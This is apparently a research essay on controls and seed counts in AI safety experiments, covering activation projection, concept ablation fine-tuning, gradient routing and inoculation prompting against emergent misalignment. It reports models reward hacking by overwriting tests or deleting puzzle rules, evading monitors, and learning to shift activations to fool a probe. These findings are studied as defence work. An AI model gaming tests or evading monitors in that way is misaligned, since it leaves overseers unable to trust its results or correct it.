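A method can work for a reason other than the one its authors give, and Deng and colleagues' results don't rule this out for their trusted directions. One way to test for it is to run a matched control, which is identical to the method except for the ingredient that supposedly causes the effect. If the control does as well as the method, that ingredient wasn't responsible.

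### What each control rules out

Suppose a developer removes a "misalignment direction" from a model's activations during fine-tuning, and the model misbehaves less afterwards. Five controls test different explanations for the improvement.

- A run without the projection keeps the same data, added parameters and amount of training. If it does as well, the improvement came from the rest of the recipe.
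- A run that removes a random subspace of equal rank takes out the same number of directions. If it does as well, any few directions would have served.
- A run that makes a random change of equal size alters the activations by the same amount. If it does as well, the disturbance mattered and its direction didn't.
- A run with a placebo direction uses a direction calculated in the same way from examples with an unrelated meaning. If it does as well, either any meaningful direction works or something is wrong with the test.
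- A run with the sign reversed pushes the activations the opposite way. If it does as well, the method doesn't work by moving the model away from misalignment.

Placebo controls can also test prompts. Inoculation prompting asks the model for the bad behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards, which is meant to make the model less likely to learn to misbehave by default. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that only prompts with a suitable meaning were effective. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared an inoculation prompt with a scrambled one of the same length, which had about a tenth of the effect on the first training step.

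### Why equal rank is not enough

A random subspace of equal rank sounds like a fair match, but it is often far too weak. Take an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers and a random subspace with $k$ directions. No direction is more likely than any other, so on average the subspace holds a share of the vector's squared length equal to its share of the dimensions:

$$\text{average of } \frac{|Px|^2}{|x|^2} = \frac{k}{d},$$

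where $P$ projects onto the subspace. Nadaf's main experiment has $k = 4$ and $d = 5{,}120$, which gives 0.08%. After the projection, the vector is still about 99.96% as long as before. A random subspace would need 512 directions to hold a tenth of the squared length.

Directions that researchers extract from a model usually carry much more of the variance in its representations than random directions do. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compared a direction learned from labelled texts with 500 random directions in five sets of representations. The learned direction carried between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance, while random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%, so the learned direction carried at least six times as much in every set. If removing a learned direction changes a model's behaviour and removing a random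 one doesn't, the learned direction may simply have carried more information of every kind.

When a method removes many directions, the same control can be too strong. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed part-of-speech information from BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any removal.

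| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean Projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

BERT's representations have 768 dimensions, so removing 765 random directions leaves three. That would ruin almost any model, so the comparison can't show whether INLP lowered accuracy by removing part-of-speech information. The 45 random directions hold about 6% of a representation's squared length on average, and removing them barely affected accuracy.

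Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also put the correct part-of-speech labels back to see whether accuracy recovered. It rose to 96.8% after Mean Projection and 92.2% after INLP, which suggests that INLP had destroyed more unrelated information. But 96.8% is higher than the original accuracy, so the labels probably supplied more information than the projection had removed.

A control can match the amount of change instead of the number of directions. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes randomly chosen features one at a time until the total removed is as long as the part the real method removes, within a set tolerance.

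The right control also depends on whether the method removes something or adds it. Removing a random direction takes away almost nothing, but adding a long random vector gives the activations values they rarely have, which may do more harm than adding the real vector. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) therefore controls for each feature it tests with 20 others that a sparse autoencoder learned at the same layer, adding them at the same positions and with the same length.

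*SteerCheck* (2026) compares a direction with three kinds of random alternative. The first matches the real direction only in length. The second lies within the eight dimensions where the activations vary most. The third reuses the pairs of examples behind the real direction but randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. This keeps the data and the calculation but breaks the link to the label, although the result can still point partly along the real direction by chance.

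High-variance directions can overlap with the target too. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell which of 30 characters a chat model was playing by comparing its activations. For a Llama model, the score was 0.771 using all dimensions, where guessing gives 0.5. Using only ten directions chosen with labels raised it to 0.909, while using the ten highest-variance directions lowered it to 0.749. The highest-variance directions therefore still contained plenty of information about the character, so if removing them reduced a persona-related behaviour, that wouldn't prove the effect was nonspecific.

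### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) applies a projection to a model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Casademunt et al. (2025) introduced it to make a model learn a task without relying on a chosen concept. To prevent emergent misalignment, they looked for directions in which activations changed during ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code. According to the summary in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), removing these directions cut misalignment about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

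An activation projection during training also changes the gradient, so in a follow-up Casademunt tested the two effects separately. If $\text{sg}(\cdot)$ marks a quantity that training treats as a constant, the three versions are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{full CAFT:}\quad & x' = x - Px \\
\text{activations only:}\quad & x' = x - \text{sg}(Px) \\
\text{gradients only:}\quad & x' = x - Px + \text{sg}(Px)
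\end{aligned}$$

The activations-only version gives later layers the same input as full CAFT but lets the whole gradient through. The gradients-only version leaves the activation unchanged and blocks the gradient along the removed directions. Casademunt ran both versions on the two models from the original paper and got opposite results.

| Version | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Full CAFT | Works | Works |
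| Activations only | Almost as good as full CAFT | No reduction in misalignment |
| Gradients only | Does not work | Most of the effect of full CAFT |

A random-subspace control tests whether the chosen directions matter, but it could not have revealed this difference because it changes the activations and the gradient together.

The explanation may depend on where the activations start. Projection moves them to zero along the removed directions. If they normally lie on the harmless side of zero, this moves them towards misalignment. The model already behaves more like the training data, so training pushes it less towards misalignment. The persona vectors that Kaczér and colleagues added during training work on the same principle. If the activations normally lie on the misaligned side, projection moves them away from misalignment and can help only by blocking the gradient.

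Casademunt tested this by adding a fixed vector during training instead of applying the projection. In the model where changing the activations had been enough, the vector worked when it pointed in the same direction as the projection's average change, and in the other model when it pointed in the opposite direction. Both results fit the explanation, though the vector had to be three to five times as long as the average change to come close to CAFT's full effect.

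It is less clear why blocking the gradient failed in one of the models. Casademunt suggests that later layers may have learned to read more from the blocked directions, or that training may have found other misaligned directions to use.

### Subtracting a direction can backfire

Drake and Eberstadt found an even larger effect of sign. They fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting a persona vector, calculated from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training seeds. With random vectors of the same length, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%, below the ordinary rate for each seed.

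Subtracting a direction differs from projecting it out. Suppose an activation has the value $a$ along the persona direction. Subtraction changes it to $a - c$, and training can compensate by raising $a$. When the subtraction stops, the increase remains and the model is more misaligned than before. Projection sets the value to zero whatever $a$ is, so raising $a$ has no effect.

Drake and Eberstadt take the result as a warning against removing the direction when the training data is openly harmful, but their experiment with openly harmful data used subtraction. They tested projection on insecure code, with low-rank adapters on a 32-billion-parameter model. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. Each figure comes from one training run. They describe the random direction as matched in norm, but a projection doesn't depend on the length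 of the vector that defines it, so the matching helps only if the parts removed were equally large.

They also report that the model kept its narrow skill of writing insecure code, since 8.0% of its code was insecure, compared with 10.4% with the random direction. But the ordinary fine-tune scored 27.8% on what appears to be the same measure. If it is the same, both projections interfered with the task, and the comparison with the random direction doesn't show this because that projection lowered the score almost as much.

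### Removing a persona subspace

Nadaf tested projection with openly harmful data. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after describing the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, differences in the activations over their words came from the description. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference at each of three layers, then fine-tuned the model on harmful financial advice.

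Some runs projected this persona subspace out of the activations during training, and others projected it out of the weight gradient. Nadaf switched off every projection before testing. The last column shows the share of answers that still contained the narrow bad advice the model had been trained to give.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune | 27.7% | 90% |
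| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89% |
| Two types of weight matrix only, no projection | 26.7% | 80% |
| Same, persona subspace removed from weight gradient | 26.6% | 82% |
| Same, only the persona part of the gradient kept | 11.5% | 51% |

The random subspace is a weak control for the contrast between 0.0% and 27.5%, because it has only four of 5,120 directions at each layer and removing it hardly alters the activations. Nadaf acknowledges that the persona subspace holds a much larger share of the activations, and that no control matched this share. All three training seeds also used the same random subspace, though more draws would probably have made little difference, since nearly every random subspace this small is harmless to remove. A random subspace with as large a share of the activations as the persona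 subspace would be a much harder test.

Nadaf's experiments on the model before fine-tuning provide better evidence that the direction matters. Adding the leading persona direction to the model's activations raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%, with 98% of answers still coherent. Random vectors of the same length, which control for the size of the change, produced no misalignment over the same range.

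The persona subspace partly overlaps with a direction for the model's normal assistant behaviour, so the projection might have merely damaged that behaviour. Another run tested this by removing the overlap from the projection first, and misalignment was still 0.0%.

The successful projection also removed the behaviour that the fine-tune was meant to teach. Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points on this loss, but the actual loss was 90 points. A model with no fine-tuning would presumably get about the same two scores. The experiment therefore shows that the projection prevents misalignment, but not that it separates broad misalignment from a narrow skill.

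Part of the problem is that Nadaf scored the narrow behaviour and the misalignment on the same alignment scale, so anything that makes all answers better aligned lowers both. A benign fine-tune kept 100% of its task under the same projection, but this measure would have guaranteed that too. Nadaf didn't test whether the projection removed misalignment or the ability to portray a bad character at all.

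The failure of the weight-gradient projection doesn't contradict Casademunt's success with gradients. Casademunt blocked the backward signal, while Nadaf blocked changes to two types of weight matrix along the persona subspace, so training could still produce the same behaviour through other changes. The result also doesn't count against the gradient projection that Azarbal and colleagues used, which needs no persona direction.

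The timing of the projection also mattered. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace only while an already misaligned model was writing its answers, misalignment fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. Removing a random subspace instead gave 28.2%. The persona subspace is apparently more important for learning the behaviour than for producing it, though a projection this late may simply be a weaker intervention.

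### The vampire placebo

Gradient routing is meant to confine an unwanted behaviour to a part of the model that developers can later delete, by letting examples of the behaviour update only that part. This normally requires labels. An experiment posted online in 2026 tested whether a steering vector could replace them in Wong's coding environment. The vector was the average difference in activations between cheating and honest solutions to the same problems. If the vector classified an answer as a hack, training routed that answer's gradient into the deletable part.

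The experiment included a placebo vector calculated from texts about vampires and werewolves.

| Direction used for routing | Hacking after deletion |
|---|---|
| No routing | 32.3% |
| Cheating versus honest solutions | 0.0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.0% |
| Random | 9.4% |

A researcher with only the random control might have concluded that the vector's meaning mattered. The placebo suggested otherwise, so the experimenter looked for a flaw in the environment. To save time, the experimenter had included four hacks written by another model in each early batch, while the model in training wrote all the other answers. The two models' answers differed in so many ways that even a direction about vampires could separate them. Routing had learned to distinguish between the models' writing rather than between hacks and honest solutions.

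The gap between the random direction and the other two is also weak evidence. If the percentages come from the 32 evaluation prompts, 9.4% is three hacks and 0.0% is none. If three hacks were split at random between two groups of 32 answers, all three would land in the same group 24% of the time. Even the difference between the random direction and no routing is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.06 if 32.3% means ten hacks in 32. The random direction also lay outside the subspace the adapter worked in, while both meaningful directions lay inside it, so the random control differed from them in more than its meaning.

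A later test used only the model's own answers and measured how well each direction identified hacks. The score runs from 0 to 1 and mainly penalises honest answers wrongly flagged as hacks. With activations, the vector from hand-written solutions scored 0.37 and the vampire placebo 0.26, compared with 0.69 for a direction fitted to the true labels. With weight gradients, the placebo scored 0.37 and the hand-written vector 0.19. No steering vector scored above 0.45, which was too low for routing to work.

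The experimenter then dropped the classifier and used the vector only to set the starting weights of two adapters, so that one would be more inclined to learn hacks. Deleting that adapter after training reduced hacking from 52.9% to 19.5%. As a control, the experimenter reversed the vector's sign, which should have put the honest solutions in the deleted adapter and left the hacks behind. Hacking was still only 22%, 2.5 points higher than with the original sign, and the model solved 15% of the problems instead of 17.2%. Most of the reduction therefore doesn't seem to depend on the vector's direction.

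### GRAFT with and without routing

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method that adds two sets of new neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Answers that a monitor flags as hacks update only the forget adapter, at twice the usual strength. All other answers update both adapters. The model also trains with the retain adapter alone on separate problems that don't allow hacking. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

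The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model earns no extra reward by evading it. This is GRAFT's main advantage over penalising flagged answers, because a penalty teaches the model to hack in ways that the monitor misses.

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles, such as reaching 98 from the numbers 44, 19 and 35. The model returned a solution together with a test file and earned full reward if the solution passed that test. A monitor detected tests that the model had rewritten to pass every answer, but it missed other hacks, such as deleting the rule that each number must appear exactly once. When flagged answers were penalized, the model stopped using the hack that the monitor could detect but deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers.

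GRAFT reduced all hacking to 1.6%. To test the role of routing, Ward and colleagues ran a variant that updated both adapters on every answer and still deleted one at the end. It matched GRAFT when the puzzles didn't allow hacking, but hacked in about 22% of its answers when they did. Routing therefore explains the drop from about 22% to 1.6%, but not the improvement in arithmetic.

Ordinary reinforcement learning led to hacking in most answers. The version without routing led to less hacking, perhaps because of the hack-free problems, the deleted adapter or the learning rate, which was a third of the rate for ordinary training. Comparing the full method only with ordinary training would therefore have overstated the effect of routing.

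The training on hack-free problems made no significant difference in the arithmetic experiment. Without it, the model hacked in 0.4% of its answers and solved 77.8% of the puzzles, compared with 79.2% for full GRAFT. But it mattered in six toy environments with a much smaller model. Without it, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of them and below the untrained model's level in a third.

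None of the main baselines uses a monitor that flags the same number of answers at random. Such a baseline would show whether GRAFT needs to route hacks in particular. One result from the toy environments suggests that it matters which answers the monitor flags. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in an addition task, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time.

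Inoculation prompting, a simpler method, also matched GRAFT on both hacking and the intended task in an easier setting where only half of the arithmetic prompts allowed hacking.

The value of routing in supervised fine-tuning depended on the test prompt. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded solutions to coding tasks, half of which contained hacks, and tested it on 99 new tasks. When the prompt told the model to cheat, GRAFT never hacked, while the version without routing hacked on about 80% of tasks and a model trained only on honest solutions hacked on about 30%. Without that instruction, GRAFT and the version without routing both hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more of them correctly. Each method was trained once. The 80-point gap is far too large to come from the choice of tasks, but the smaller differences may be noise. Never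 hacking isn't always the better result, because a developer might want a model to find exploits when instructed to.

### Why routing might work

The comparison shows that routing helped with the arithmetic puzzles, but it doesn't show how routing prevented hacks that the monitor never flagged. Ward and colleagues give three possible mechanisms.

- Preempting exploration means that the model already earns full reward with detected hacks, so it has little reason to discover others.
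- Inoculation means that the forget adapter already makes undetected hacks likely during training, so those hacks produce only small updates to the retain adapter.
- Absorption means that the forget adapter already contains features useful for hacking, so an undetected hack strengthens those features instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter.

Preempting exploration is consistent with the results of the arithmetic experiment, where undetected hacks never became common. It can't explain the supervised results, because the recorded solutions were fixed in advance. It also can't explain the results in the toy environments where the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training.

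The evidence on the other two mechanisms is limited. In the supervised experiment, GRAFT did better than a method that trains the forget adapter first and then freezes it. A frozen adapter can still inoculate but can't absorb anything new, so this result suggests that inoculation isn't the whole explanation, though it rests on one run per method. If absorption were occurring, undetected hacks should produce larger gradients in the forget adapter than in the retain adapter, but Ward and colleagues saw no strong separation in exploratory tests.

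No one has directly tested either mechanism. One test would be to train normally until the forget adapter has learned the detected hacks, then continue training two copies of the model, with that adapter frozen in one. If undetected hacks spread to the retain adapter only in the frozen copy, absorption was probably preventing the spread in the other. If they spread in neither, inoculation could be enough to prevent it.

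### A minimal comparison

A researcher who proposes a projection or routing method could start with the runs below. Each needs a score for the unwanted behaviour, a test of general ability, and a separate score for the intended skill, on its own scale to avoid Nadaf's problem. Even if the real direction beats all $N$ random directions, the p-value can't be lower than $1/(N+1)$, so reaching 5% takes at least 19 random draws.

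| Run | What it means if this run does as well as the full method |
|---|---|
| Model before any training | The method may work by preventing learning |
| Ordinary training | The method has no benefit on this test |
| Full method without the named ingredient | The rest of the recipe produces the gain |
| Random subspace of equal rank | Any few directions are enough |
| Random change of equal size | The amount of change matters, not its direction |
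| Placebo direction from the same calculation | Any meaningful direction works, or the test is confounded |
| Reversed sign, if the method has one | The claimed direction of movement is wrong or irrelevant |
| Changed activations with the full gradient | Blocking the gradient is unnecessary |
| Blocked gradient with unchanged activations | Changing the activations is unnecessary |

Researchers with little compute should run the placebo and the version without the named ingredient before testing a random subspace of equal rank. A small random subspace in a large model is so easy to beat that the comparison provides little evidence either way.

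## How differences between training runs inflate gains

Two training runs of the same method rarely give the same score. The training seed fixes the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, influences which answers the model samples. Small early differences change which answers earn reward, and later updates build on those differences. If a researcher trains an elaborate method and a projection baseline once each, a gap of several points may come from the seeds rather than the methods.

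Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem before they worked on language models. In 2018 Henderson and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published results on Atari games and found that conclusions based on average scores often changed once they allowed for the small number of runs.

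Language models vary between runs too. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve a small Qwen model, most standard deviations over three seeds were between one and three points, but the largest was 6.9. The spread can depend on the method. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) introduces a method that trains an input image. On one task, its scores over three seeds ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%, while two simpler methods, including LoRA, stayed within 1.6 points. A stable baseline therefore doesn't show that a new method is stable.

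Three runs also give a poor estimate of how much scores vary between runs. If scores follow a normal distribution and three runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 1 to nearly 13 points.

### The test-overwriting benchmark

Wong, Engels and Nanda's 2025 benchmark compares ways to stop Qwen3-4B from overwriting the tests in Wong's coding environment. They trained each version for 200 GRPO steps with three seeds. Without intervention, the model found the loophole in every run, usually after 80 to 100 steps. The finished models hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they overwrote the tests even though their code was correct.

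Two of the interventions need a monitor that flags hacks. One, a penalty, cancels the reward for correctness when the monitor flags an answer. The other, screening, drops flagged answers from the update, so training neither rewards nor punishes them. The monitors were the true labels, the true labels with some randomly flipped to give 90% or 70% accuracy, a linear classifier on the model's activations (a probe), and another language model acting as judge. The table gives some of the results.

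| Intervention | Monitor | Result over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | True labels | About 0% hacking |
| Penalty | 90% accurate | 15% hacking on average, one run broke out |
| Penalty | Probe | 0% hacking, no run broke out |
| Screening | True labels | 0.9% hacking |
| Screening | Probe | One run broke out |
| Screening | Judge | Two runs broke out |

With the true labels, both interventions also gave better coding performance than training with the loophole closed. Less accurate monitors reduced performance, and penalties reduced it by about two points more than screening did at the same monitor accuracy.

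Inoculation prompting gave the least consistent results. Models from some runs rarely hacked once the prompt no longer included a request for hacks, while models from other runs had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that best prevented this also reduced coding performance the most. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a much better result on arithmetic puzzles, where two Qwen models hacked almost every time during training and almost never after the prompt changed. That study used a different task, different models and a prompt that described the loophole exactly, so the results don't directly conflict.

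Most runs with a penalty or screening either hacked little or not at all, or ended up hacking 40% to 60% of the time. The 15% average in the table therefore probably doesn't match the rate of any of its three runs. If two were near zero, the third hacked about 45% of the time.

A breakout can reinforce itself because of how the reward was set. Correct code earned 3 points and properly formatted code another 0.5. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earned 0.5 points nine times in ten and 3.5 points otherwise, or 0.8 on average, while an honest wrong answer earned only 0.5. On a problem the model couldn't solve, hacking therefore had a higher average reward than failing honestly, and a few hacks that slipped past the monitor early on could start a breakout. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also lists variability across training runs among the main difficulties.

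### How little three seeds can show

Suppose that, on average, one in three runs of a method breaks out, and a run that breaks out ends at 50% hacking. A researcher who trains three seeds will see zero, one, two or three of them break out.

| Breakouts in three runs | Average hacking | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 17% | 44% |
| 2 | 33% | 22% |
| 3 | 50% | 4% |

If each run has a two-thirds chance of looking clean, all three runs look clean about 30% of the time, since $(2/3)^3 \approx 0.30$. Two researchers who each tested the same method with three seeds would get different averages about two times in three, with a gap of at least 17 points. In those cases, if they had given the method two names, one version would appear clearly better.

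The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result. If a method fails with probability $p$, then $n$ runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a method fails in none of three training runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. With no failures in eight runs, that bound falls to 31%, which is still far too high for a developer who needs the method to work on the one training run that matters.

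Comparing two methods is even harder, because three runs of each can't produce a difference that is significant at the usual 5% level. The most extreme result is that one method never breaks out and the other always does. If the methods were equally good and three of the six runs broke out, the chance that all three belonged to one particular method would be 1 in 20. A two-sided exact test counts both directions, so $p = 0.10$. With four runs of each, a perfect split gives $p = 0.03$. If one method breaks out in a third of its runs and the other never does, it takes about 15 runs of each before the expected result (five breakouts against zero) reaches $p = 0.04$.

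Some of the benchmark's conclusions look weaker after these calculations. The probe penalty appeared to work better than the penalty from the 90% accurate monitor, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. Wong and colleagues suggested that the probe might detect early signs of hacking. But the probe penalty had no breakouts in three runs and the monitor penalty had one in three, which is no evidence of a difference. They also concluded that penalties prevent hacking better than screening does. Across five monitors with three seeds each, 1 of 15 penalty runs and 4 of 15 screening runs ended above 20% hacking, and an exact test gives $p = 0.33$.

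### What changed with ten seeds

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used the coding environment again, this time with ten seeds per setting. Screening with the true labels had left only 0.9% hacking in the three-seed benchmark, but hacking emerged in four of the ten runs with this screening.

They also found out why. Screening removed every hack but kept answers that overwrote the tests and had correct code, since these don't count as hacks. Those answers still earned full reward, so the model overwrote tests more often, eventually even when its code was wrong. Unlike a penalty, which trains the model to avoid hacking, screening only stops hacks from being rewarded.

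If the true breakout rate is 40%, three seeds would all stay clean 22% of the time, so the earlier result could easily have been luck. But the newer runs lasted 400 steps rather than 200, and some of the breakouts may have needed the extra steps. The 40% estimate is also imprecise, because four breakouts in ten seeds gives a 95% interval of 12% to 74%.

Another experiment in the follow-up shows that a method's results can depend on the seeds used. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from the first three hacking runs and used it as a penalty in reruns with those three seeds and in runs with seven new ones. It suppressed hacking in both groups. With the new seeds, however, the models learned to shift their internal activations so that the probe's score for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score didn't change with the original seeds. A researcher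 who had tested only the original seeds would have concluded that models don't learn to evade this probe.

Even ten seeds can be too few for a yes-or-no outcome. When Wong and colleagues replaced hard training problems with easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs that hacked fell from ten in ten to six in ten, but an exact test of that drop gives $p = 0.09$. Timing provides stronger evidence, because the step at which hacking begins carries more information per run than a yes or no. Hacking began about 70 steps later on the easier problems, with $p$ below 0.001.

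### Testing more problems doesn't replace training more models

The 2025 benchmark reported many differences as significant at the 1% level despite using only three runs, because its statistical test counted each test problem, rather than each run, as one independent observation (the unit of analysis). For each problem, the researchers averaged 30 scores (ten answers from each of three models), then compared methods with a test that paired the problems. With over a hundred problems, such a test can detect small differences.

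When a significance test generalises only over problems, a significant result means that the three trained models would probably still differ from the others on new problems of the same kind. But a developer who wants to use the method will train a new model, and the test provides no evidence about how much that model might differ from the first three.

Suppose three training runs hack 0%, 0% and 45% of the time on 100 problems. The average hacking rate is 15%, and suppose the standard deviation between problems is 15 points. Treating problems as the unit gives a 95% interval from 12% to 18%, while treating runs as the unit gives one from about −50% to 80%. A negative rate is impossible, which shows that the usual formula suits such lopsided data badly. But an exact calculation of the share of runs that hack, based on one run in three, also gives a wide interval, from 1% to 91%.

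With the test problems held fixed, the variance of an average over $R$ runs with $n$ answers each is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{R\,n},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between runs and $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ the spread between answers from one model. Collecting more answers shrinks only the second term. In the example, the first term alone contributes a standard error of 15 points, however many answers the researcher collects.

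### Picking the best method, and the best seed

Selection makes the problem worse because researchers usually highlight the method that scored best. If seven methods are equally good and their average scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the top scorer will on average look 1.35 standard errors better than it is. With a standard deviation of 8 points between runs and three seeds per method, the standard error is 4.6 points, so luck adds about 6 points to the top score on average and puts it nearly 3 points ahead of the runner-up. Azarbal and colleagues compared seven methods. They used six seeds for sycophancy, which reduces the effect of selection, but it is still another reason to treat projection's first place there as tentative.

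Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* gives a small example. Its author was trying to build a model that scored higher on a flawed measure of skill at the word game Wordle while playing worse. One candidate passed the test for this but failed when the author repeated the test, so the author had to withdraw the candidate.

A paper can also give one seed more prominence than the others, even if nobody chose it for its score. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, introduce Cue-GRPO, which gives extra credit to correct solutions that use a rare approach. They trained models with Cue-GRPO and with ordinary GRPO, using three seeds for each, and tested them on 90 competition maths problems. The table shows Cue-GRPO's gain in percentage points. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and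 pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 answers is.

| Seed | Gain at pass@1 | Gain at pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (main results) | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Average | +0.1 | +3.4 |

The main seed gives the largest gain in both columns. On single answers, the average gain over three seeds is about zero (95% interval −1.8 to +2.1), although the main results show a gain of one point. The evidence for a gain at pass@256 is much stronger, with an interval from 0.8 to 6.0. Cao and colleagues deserve credit for reporting every seed, which made this calculation possible. Their significance test pairs the 90 problems but uses only the main seed ($p = 0.049$), so it has the same limitation as the tests in the 2025 benchmark.

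Their ablations show that even reusing a seed doesn't remove the variation. They retrained ordinary GRPO for the ablation with the same settings and seed (42). It scored 32.6 on a summary measure for budgets of up to 128 answers, compared with 35.0 in the main experiment. Some of that 2.4-point difference comes from sampling new answers for the evaluation. Still, it is larger than the 2.1 points by which grouping solutions by approach beat grouping them at random, so this ablation can't establish that the grouping matters.

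### Better ways to report runs

Researchers should give every method the same number of seeds and fix that number before looking at results. A method that fails in one run out of three, on average, will show at least one failure 70% of the time with three seeds and 98% of the time with ten. A baseline with ten runs can therefore look less safe than a new method with three, even if the two are equally reliable. Adding seeds only until the new method looks better also biases the comparison in its favor.

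It can also help to pair the seeds, which means training both methods on the same problems in the same order and analysing the difference for each seed. The benefit may be small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained groups of five small language models and varied the starting weights, the data order or both. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both varied and 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, so sharing the data order would have reduced the noise by only about 7%. In reinforcement learning, two runs that begin with the same problems soon produce different answers and so learn from different data.

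A plot should show every run as its own point. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, because a few extreme runs can distort an ordinary average. This is sensible for game scores but dangerous for reward hacking, because if two runs in ten break out, the interquartile mean discards both and makes the method look clean. When runs either stay clean or break out, the number of breakouts is more useful than any average. In 2026, Wong and colleagues used the share of runs that hacked as one of their main measures.

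Researchers should compute intervals across training runs. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) does this well. It searched the same nine combinations of settings for a new reinforcement learning method and for GRPO, then trained each with five seeds. The new method scored 61.4% (interval 60.8% to 62.0%), and GRPO scored 53.8% (52.9% to 54.7%). Every run of the new method beat every run of GRPO. If the methods were equally good, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The study also tested the new method's two main components separately and together, again with five matched seeds, so the evidence for the method's mechanism doesn't depend on single runs.

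Finally, after choosing the best of several methods, the researcher needs to retrain both it and the simple baseline with new seeds, and estimate the gain from the new runs alone. Retraining only the chosen method isn't enough, because the baseline's original score may have been low by chance.

### Can researchers afford more seeds?

The obvious objection to training with many random seeds is the computing time it takes. Each run in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study took 8 to 12 hours on one H200, a high-end graphics processor, and the study's 670 runs took between 5,000 and 8,000 processor-hours in total. Few academic groups can devote that much computing time to one paper. Projection adds little computation to a run, but it needs as many seeds as the elaborate method it is compared with.

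Comparing projection with one other method takes much less computing than the whole study. With ten seeds each, it would take 160 to 240 processor-hours. In 2025, the most expensive runs in the original benchmark cost about $60 each, so twenty would have cost about $1,200. Researchers can also reduce the number of runs by using fewer seeds in a first stage. Testing seven methods with ten seeds each takes 70 runs. Screening all seven with three seeds each, then running the winner and the baseline with ten new seeds each, takes 41. Because the seeds are new, choosing the winner in the first stage doesn't bias the final comparison. However, with only three seeds per method, the first stage may eliminate the best one.

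Even ten runs may be impractical for large models, but a little repetition can still prevent mistakes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Checking the results with different seeds took only one additional training run and overturned five conclusions in the draft. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or recipe. With all three seeds, however, the model reasoned entirely in Greek, and its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The paper recommends running this check before the ablations to find out which measures are steady enough to be worth comparing.

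A single training run can still support some claims. If the model learns to hack during that run, the method doesn't always prevent hacking. A run without hacking shows that the method can succeed, but gives almost no evidence of how often it will, and a lead of a few points over projection could disappear with a different seed.

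## How short training runs inflate gains

Running more seeds doesn't correct the comparison if every run stops too early. Suppose ordinary training starts to produce hacks at step 50, and a new method only makes the model learn four times more slowly, so hacking starts at step 200. A researcher who compares the two after 100 steps will see hacking in every baseline run and in none of the runs with the new method, and may report that the method prevents hacking completely.

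### Prevention or delay

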